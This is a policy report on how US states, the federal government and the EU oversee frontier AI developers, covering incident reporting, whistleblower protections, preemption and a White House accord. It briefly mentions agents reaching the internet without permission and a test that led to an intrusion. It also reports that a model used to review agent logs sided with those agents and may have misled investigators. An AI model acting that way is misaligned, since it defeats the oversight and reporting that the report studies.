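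According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California's emergency office receives the reports but has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken the law. A truthful report of dangerous but lawful conduct might therefore prompt no action. As the California State Assembly described it, an earlier version of SB 53 would have sent incident reports straight to the attorney general.

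New York made a similar change. The original RAISE Act let the attorney general read developers' unredacted safety protocols. Under the final version, developers instead send reports to the new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The department has long investigated banks and insurers, but nobody has yet tested the limits of the new office's power to question AI developers.

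The EU AI Office has the strongest formal powers. If a developer's documents are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself, appoint independent experts to help, and request access to the model through the company's programming interface or source code. None of the American state laws gives an agency a comparable right to test a model.

Using such powers takes staff and money. New York's office hired its first full-time employee only in September, but it can bill large developers for its costs. The European Commission said in 2025 that the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many work on research funding and industrial policy. California's complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta.

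In the outside investigation, three experts used $400,000 of computing to study about a week of activity, because the agents' records were far too long for people to read. They relied heavily on AI to analyze the records, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A state agency would face the same problem with fewer experts.

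### Who can blow the whistle in California

If a company notices a problem but doesn't report it, an employee may be the only person willing to tell the state. SB 53 gives the most protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. They can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

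Other employees have narrower protection under California's general whistleblower law. They can report what they reasonably believe is a violation of any law, including SB 53. A false public statement about a model's safety or a failure to keep a commitment in a safety framework would qualify.

Suppose several people at a developer learn that its agents have been reaching the internet without permission.

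| Who wants to warn the state | Protected against retaliation? |
|---|---|
| Safety employee with good reason to fear a catastrophe | Yes, before any harm occurs |
| Safety employee who fears only a small attack | Only if they reasonably believe the company is breaking a law |
| Engineer with no responsibility for safety incidents | Only if they reasonably believe the company is breaking a law |
| Contractor who tests models | Probably not |
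| Outside evaluator | No |

SB 53 gives some protection before harm occurs, because covered employees can warn of a future catastrophe and any employee can report a violation that has hurt nobody. The San Francisco Public Press goes too far in classifying the law as giving none. But the bar is high for warning about a danger that breaks no law, because the danger must meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the newspaper that an employee would need "a crystal ball". The law requires only reasonable cause to believe, not proof, but an engineer may not want to risk a career on that difference.

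Early drafts of the bill protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees. Amendments made in the bill's last weeks, between September 2 and September 5, 2025, removed those three groups and narrowed the dangers that people could report. When asked for the names of those involved in the changes, Senator Wiener's office said it could not answer. According to the newspaper's comparison, federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railroads protect contractors as well as employees and let people report any safety hazard.

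Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. Gandhi argued that if too many people had these protections, some would use them unfairly against companies, which were also worried about their trade secrets. This would be a good argument against protecting leaks to the press, but it is much weaker here because SB 53 protects only reports to government or within the company, and whistleblower reports to the state are exempt from public records requests.

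The state penalty for retaliation is also small. LawAI puts the maximum at $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for a developer's other breaches of SB 53. An employee's own lawsuit for damages is a greater threat to the developer. But much of an AI researcher's wealth may be in company shares. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, told a Senate hearing that departing employees could lose all their equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped that policy in 2024, but the San Francisco Public Press notes that SB 53 does not mention companies taking back equity in this way.

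Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. Luskin (2025) welcomed this channel and the requirement to post workplace notices of employees' rights. However, LawAI found that covered employees need only good faith to use the channel, but are protected against retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. Someone who honestly reports a mere suspicion could therefore go unprotected if the company discovers who they are.

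New York relies on its existing labor law, which protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that a danger of significant harm to even one person can meet this standard.

The EU's protection is broader in another way. The AI Office opened an online whistleblower channel in November 2025, and since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers contractors, shareholders, job applicants, and relatives who could suffer retaliation. A report doesn't have to involve a minimum number of deaths, but it must concern a breach of the law. The protection works through member states' own laws, so it may do little for an engineer in San Francisco who is fired for reporting to the AI Office.

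The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would close several of the gaps in California's law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover contractors and former employees, and protect reports of serious dangers to public safety without setting a minimum number of casualties. It would also stop companies from using employment agreements to waive these rights. The bill will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

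### Limited immunity in aviation

Aviation regulators encourage people to report their own mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake weeks before. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at TWA.

The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and others send safety reports to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. NASA cannot punish anyone, but the Federal Aviation Administration can. It normally will not fine a pilot or suspend a license for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within 10 days. This immunity does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than 2 million reports, but that total does not show how many it would have received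 without the immunity.

In 2001 Denmark began to protect aviation staff who reported incidents confidentially. Air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), from an international aviation safety network. Flying could not have become that much more dangerous in a year, so nearly all of the increase must have come from staff reporting a larger share of incidents. Immunity does not explain the whole increase, because Denmark also made it an offense not to report. The protection applied only to reports filed within 72 hours, and never to accidents.

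The method would need changes to work for AI. Aviation immunity mainly protects individual workers, while an AI incident report comes from a company. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but a regulator could hardly conceal which of a handful of developers had lost control of a thousand agents. Immunity from SB 53's penalties would also give a company little reason to report if it fears a lawsuit over the same event much more than a $1 million fine. Immunity from all lawsuits would give companies a reason to report, but it would leave victims without compensation.

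A narrower rule would keep a prompt, complete report out of court but let victims and the state prove the same facts from other evidence. It could also protect individual employees who admit their own mistakes, which is closer to what worked in aviation. Neither protection should apply when a developer hides what it knows.

### Mandatory reports on medical devices

The law can simply order companies to report failures, as it does for medical devices. American manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. The duty dates from 1984.

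Two years later, the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programs for Congress, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. The more serious the problem, the less likely it was to be reported. Congress responded in 1990 by making hospitals report as well. The FDA now receives more than 2 million reports a year, but still warns that under-reporting and incomplete information make it impossible to calculate how often a device fails.

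Many reports are late too. Of about 4.4 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received between 2019 and 2022, about 14% missed the 30-day deadline, and 9% arrived more than six months after the company learned of the event (Everhart et al., 2025). Reports go missing or arrive late even though the FDA can inspect manufacturers' complaint files, so a state office that cannot inspect a developer's logs should expect gaps.

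AI reporting has an important advantage over medical device reporting because only a few companies train frontier models, and each already records much of what its agents do. Thousands of hospitals have to notice device injuries separately, and a nurse may not realize that a device caused an injury. A regulator could compare an AI developer's reports with a sample of its logs, much as a tax authority audits a sample of returns. This would catch incidents the developer had hidden and some it had never noticed. It would work only if the law required developers to keep the logs and gave regulators the right to read them.

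### Secrecy and sharing between governments

Confidentiality makes reporting easier for companies, but it can also keep warnings from the people who need them. Arnold and Llerena criticize the limits that some states place on sharing information about companies' internal use of AI models. The federal government often has more expertise in national security, so it could do more with evidence of a dangerous unreleased model than a state emergency agency. Arnold and Llerena also want governments to be able to warn the public and vulnerable companies where appropriate.

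Sharing incident reports between states would be useful even without a new law. Once New York's 72-hour deadline takes effect on January 1, 2027, the state's new office could warn California of an incident up to 12 days before the developer has to. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending such reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Using that platform would be quicker than building a new system, and New York's office is already part of a financial regulator.

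Each additional copy of an incident report also raises the chance of a leak. A detailed account of how a model escaped could help other developers fix the same weakness, but it could also help an attacker exploit it. Security researchers often tell the affected companies about a software flaw privately, then publish the details after the companies have had time to fix it. Regulators could do the same with AI incidents and give legislators a less technical version in the meantime.

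## Conflicts between state and federal authority

California, New York and Illinois can enforce their frontier AI laws only as far as federal law allows. Congress can override a state law (preemption). A court can strike one down if it burdens trade between states too heavily or makes a company speak in violation of the First Amendment. Courts may treat the requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports differently, because a framework is public and full of the developer's own judgments, while an incident report is short, mostly factual and confidential.

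### Preemption

Express preemption occurs when a federal statute explicitly displaces certain state laws, and its scope depends on the statute's wording. Implied preemption can apply without such wording if a company cannot obey both the federal and state laws, if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, or if Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left no room for states to regulate it.

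Federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, but some state law survives even there. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal nuclear law did not bar punitive damages under state law for the contamination of a plant worker. A federal AI safety law could similarly override state disclosure rules while leaving victims free to sue under state law.

No federal statute now regulates catastrophic risk from frontier models, so the state laws have little to conflict with. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that a federal preference for another policy does not by itself override state law. A narrow conflict is still possible. If federal officials classified the details of an incident, a developer could not lawfully send them to California, and federal law would prevail.

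Federal agencies can also preempt state law, but only if Congress has authorized them to. In *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, Bullock (2025) doubts that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has such authority over AI disclosure, because past court decisions imply that AI systems are neither "telecommunications services" nor "information services" under the law the FCC administers.

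The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a different theory on July 1, 2026, under which a company may deceive consumers if it steers a model's answers away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law, according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. The proposal is guidance, which generally cannot preempt state law by itself. It would also be hard to use against SB 53, because neither a safety framework nor an incident report requires a model to change its answers.

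### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and courts have inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce on their own. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo written for an industry group, applies this doctrine to state AI laws.

Courts nearly always strike down a state law that favors local companies over out-of-state ones. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), they strike down other state laws only if the burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits.

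Jed Stiglitz of Cornell University told Axios (*Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court*, 2025) that the core of the federal argument "requires discrimination by one state against other states". SB 53 does not favor California companies, since its thresholds are the same for everyone and many of the companies it burdens are based in the state.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that laws like New York's RAISE Act fail the *Pike* test because they are unlikely to deliver the safety benefits they promise. Bullock (2025) replies in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that legislators, not judges, should decide whether a safety law is worthwhile. Bullock draws on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were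 in other states. Six of the nine justices nonetheless preserved the *Pike* test, so a company could still win by proving a very large burden on interstate commerce.

That would be hard for either document, since a developer can publish one framework for the whole country and an incident report can be a page long. The Harvard essay argues that modern platforms can adapt their products to each state's rules. This is less true of frontier models, because a company cannot train a separate one for each state, but SB 53 does not require that. The argument against a state law would be much stronger if the law required a particular training method or banned a model's release.

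### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates what someone must say, so the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The main exception, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), lets a state require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome.

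A framework contains both facts, such as which tests the developer runs, and opinions, such as how dangerous a model must be before it needs extra safeguards. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and nearby states, blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation. The court thought the state was forcing companies to take positions on contested subjects.

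A developer could argue that catastrophic risk is just as contested. It could quote a leaked White House draft of the December 2025 executive order, which referred to the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose such a risk. California would answer that a company describing its own safety tests is not taking sides in a political dispute, and that few, if any, government interests are more compelling than preventing mass deaths. California probably has the better argument, but the outcome is uncertain.

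An incident report is safer because it mostly records what happened. A disclosure rule can be blocked even if the disclosures stay confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court blocked a California rule that made online businesses assess how their services might harm children, although the state would have kept those assessments confidential. The court objected that businesses had to give opinions about harmful content. A developer could object similarly to having to explain why a model's deception shows increased catastrophic risk, but not to reporting a death.

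The closest current case concerns a California law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data. A district court refused xAI's request to block the law, and California was defending that decision before the Ninth Circuit in July 2026, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A ruling against California would threaten requirements to disclose safety frameworks more than requirements to report incidents.

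| Challenge | Published safety framework | Confidential incident report |
|---|---|---|
| Express preemption | No federal statute yet | No federal statute yet |
| Implied preemption | Unlikely to succeed today | Unlikely, except for classified details |
| Interstate commerce | Unlikely to succeed | Very unlikely to succeed |
| Compelled speech | A serious challenge, because it includes opinions | Weaker, because it is mostly factual |

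### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and, until one exists, tells federal agencies to act against state AI laws. The order cannot itself preempt a state law. According to the text in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it directs:

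- the Justice Department to create a task force that challenges state AI laws in court;
- the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that may compel unconstitutional disclosures;
- Commerce to deny some broadband funding to states on that list;
- the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

The leaked draft had criticized SB 53 by name, but the final order did not mention it. Bullock thought the omission reduced the chance that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

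The Justice Department created its task force on January 9, 2026. The task force got its first result in Colorado, where xAI had sued on April 9 to block a law against discrimination by AI systems. The department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court then blocked the law, according to Andy Jung's commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), and Colorado later revised it. The case is weak evidence about SB 53 because Colorado conceded early and its law regulated a different subject.

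In August the department also filed in support of xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). On September 4, a federal judge refused to block the law but did not decide the First Amendment question (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). The judge also held it against xAI that the company had waited almost three months to sue (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). A developer that has complied with SB 53 since January would find it even harder to convince a judge that it needed urgent relief.

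By early December, the task force was not publicly known to have sued over any of the three frontier laws.

The funding threat may have had more effect than the lawsuits. It covers part of a $42.45 billion broadband program, and Bullock estimates that more than $21 billion of that could be at risk. By late June 2026, Commerce was over three months late in publishing its list, which also delayed the FCC. But the threat alone led Virginia legislators to hold back on AI bills, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). California and New York can better afford to lose the money.

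States could challenge any cut to their broadband money in court. In November 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled that the Transportation Department could not make its grants depend on cooperation with immigration enforcement, partly because Congress had not authorized that condition. States could make the same argument against AI-related conditions on broadband money.

### Bills in Congress

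Only Congress can preempt state AI laws broadly, and it has repeatedly declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried again to preempt state laws that December through the annual defense bill, but failed, according to LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*.

| Proposal | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
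|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | Would have paused state AI laws | Removed by the Senate |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Federal testing before release | Introduced in September 2025, not passed |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Override state laws that conflict with it | Draft, March 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Federal duties; override state laws on model development for three years | Draft, June 2026 |
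| Senate negotiators' bill | Duty of care, power to block unsafe models, override of state AI laws | Draft reported in September 2026 |

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would go much further than any of the state laws. A developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to submit it to a Department of Energy testing program and provide information on request, including the model's code and weights. The developer could not release the model until it had complied. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, whereas SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

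The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, states could not, for three years, enforce laws "specifically targeting" the development of AI models. The draft would preserve general laws, as well as state rules on the deployment and use of AI.

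That distinction would be hard to apply to the state laws, because a framework covers both training and release. A court might have to decide which of a framework's promises a state could still enforce. A state might still be able to require reports about models already on sale, as a rule on deployment, but it probably could not require a report about a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue, because it relies on general laws.

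Both sides dislike parts of the draft. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Anthropic wants any preemption to be "construed narrowly".

The Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). No state claimed such power in its final law. A milder bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would have a federal center help agencies write voluntary best practices. Jung thinks this could let agencies take over the whole field and displace state laws by implication. That seems doubtful, because voluntary advice leaves room for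 state rules.

These bills will lapse on January 3, 2027, but legislators can reintroduce them in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that this change will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. Trump could veto a standard he considered too strict.

### Early access and export controls

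Without a statute, the administration has relied on voluntary arrangements backed by older powers. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

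Export controls let the department require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or, in some cases, shares it with foreigners inside the United States. This gives the government great leverage over a developer whose model has users around the world. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, half of it from models it has to withdraw. If it withdrew them for 19 days, it would lose about $520 million in sales, or 520 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

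The federal government can stop a dangerous release much faster than any state could. But it can also stop a safe release or favor one company over another, and outsiders have little way to tell when it has done either. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on public comment and judicial review. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

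None of this preempts SB 53. A developer can give federal officials early access to a model and still publish a framework in California.

### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. (The administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".) The signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", as quoted by Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Based on the account by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, these appear to be:

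1. "robust internal controls";
2. internal audits of those controls;
3. an independent outside auditor, who assesses whether the controls work;
4. a committee of the company's board, which evaluates the auditors' reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty, according to Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*. They report that House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that fall short but did not settle how anyone would enforce the accord. If a signatory never hires an auditor, the government cannot fine it for breaking the accord, whereas Illinois will be able to seek a civil penalty for a skipped audit.

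The accord could still matter because the largest developers have now accepted outside auditing on record, which makes it harder for them to oppose an audit law as unworkable. Lawmakers could also turn its four steps into law later. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with accepting responsibility for safety. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center replied that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

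### When breaking a promise is deceptive

A company's public promise may create legal risk even if nobody can enforce it directly. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It has used this rule for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies, including some that falsely claimed to follow voluntary data protection programs. State attorneys general can make similar claims under state consumer protection laws.

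A state would have an easy case against a developer that told customers an independent auditor had approved its controls when it had hired no auditor. The accord's wording is harder to enforce because "robust" has no agreed meaning, and breaking a promise later does not prove that the promise was false when the company made it. The state would have a better case if the company never intended to comply, or kept telling customers it had controls that it had abandoned.

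The company's audience also matters. OpenAI could argue that the document its president signed at the White House was a political statement, not an advertisement. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), however, California's supreme court held that Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, which the state can punish if it is misleading. A court could treat a developer's safety assurances the same way, especially if the company repeated them to customers.

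Federal enforcement depends on the administration that negotiated the accord. The FTC normally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, only for breaking a later order. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department formed another task force in November to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. That task force too would need a violation of an existing law before it could act. State attorneys general are more likely to test the accord in court.

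### One national standard or state laws

The best argument for a national standard is that catastrophic risk crosses state borders. A pathogen made with a model's help in Ohio could kill people in every state, and federal agencies have the scientists, intelligence and security clearances to judge that danger, which an emergency office in California lacks. It is also odd for one state's legislature to decide how a company must manage risks to the whole country, since voters elsewhere have no say.

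Compliance cost is a weaker argument for now. Suppose the paperwork for each state costs $200,000 a year. Complying in three states would cost $600,000, which is trivial for a company with $20 billion in revenue. But if all 50 states passed such laws, the total would be $10 million, or 2% of revenue for a company that had just crossed the $500 million threshold. Conflicting rules would cost more. Representatives Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy warned about this in a February letter that named the RAISE Act (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter*, 2026).

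The states' best argument is that nobody else has acted. If Congress had passed the 2025 moratorium, California could not have required developers to report incidents in 2026, and no federal agency would have received the reports instead. States can also try out rules that Congress later copies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals had failed while more modest ones became law, and suggested that the enacted laws could serve as a model for a national system.

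Twenty-six attorneys general from both parties urged Congress in September to establish comprehensive regulation of AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Federal expertise is a strong reason to pass a federal law, but not to remove state laws first. A preemption bill should therefore take effect only when federal duties at least as strong as the states' are in force.

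### How SB 53 defers to federal rules

SB 53 already has a version of that arrangement for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if it is meant to address catastrophic risk and its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The federal rule doesn't have to require a report to California.

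A developer that wants to use the substitute must tell the office. The developer then complies with California's reporting rule by meeting the federal standard. Breaking the federal standard also violates SB 53, so a large developer could owe a state penalty even if the federal standard has none. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

Congress would not have to pass a law, because guidance can qualify. A federal agency could publish a voluntary reporting standard, and California could make it enforceable against any developer that chose to use it. Neither the June order nor the September accord would qualify on its known terms, because they provide for early access and audits, not incident reporting.

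The substitute covers only incident reports, so a developer would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports in California. California could lose some information because, unlike New York, it would not necessarily get a copy of each incident report.
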